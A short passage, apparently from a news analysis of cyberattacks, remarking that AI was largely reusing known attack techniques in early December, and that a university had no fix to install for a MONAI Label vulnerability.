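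AI was still not generally inventing new types of attack in early December, when Meyers remarked that it was largely doing what was already known. None of the criminal or state attacks described here required defenders to rethink their methods as Spectre did. That is less reassuring for the university, which had no fix to install for MONAI Label.
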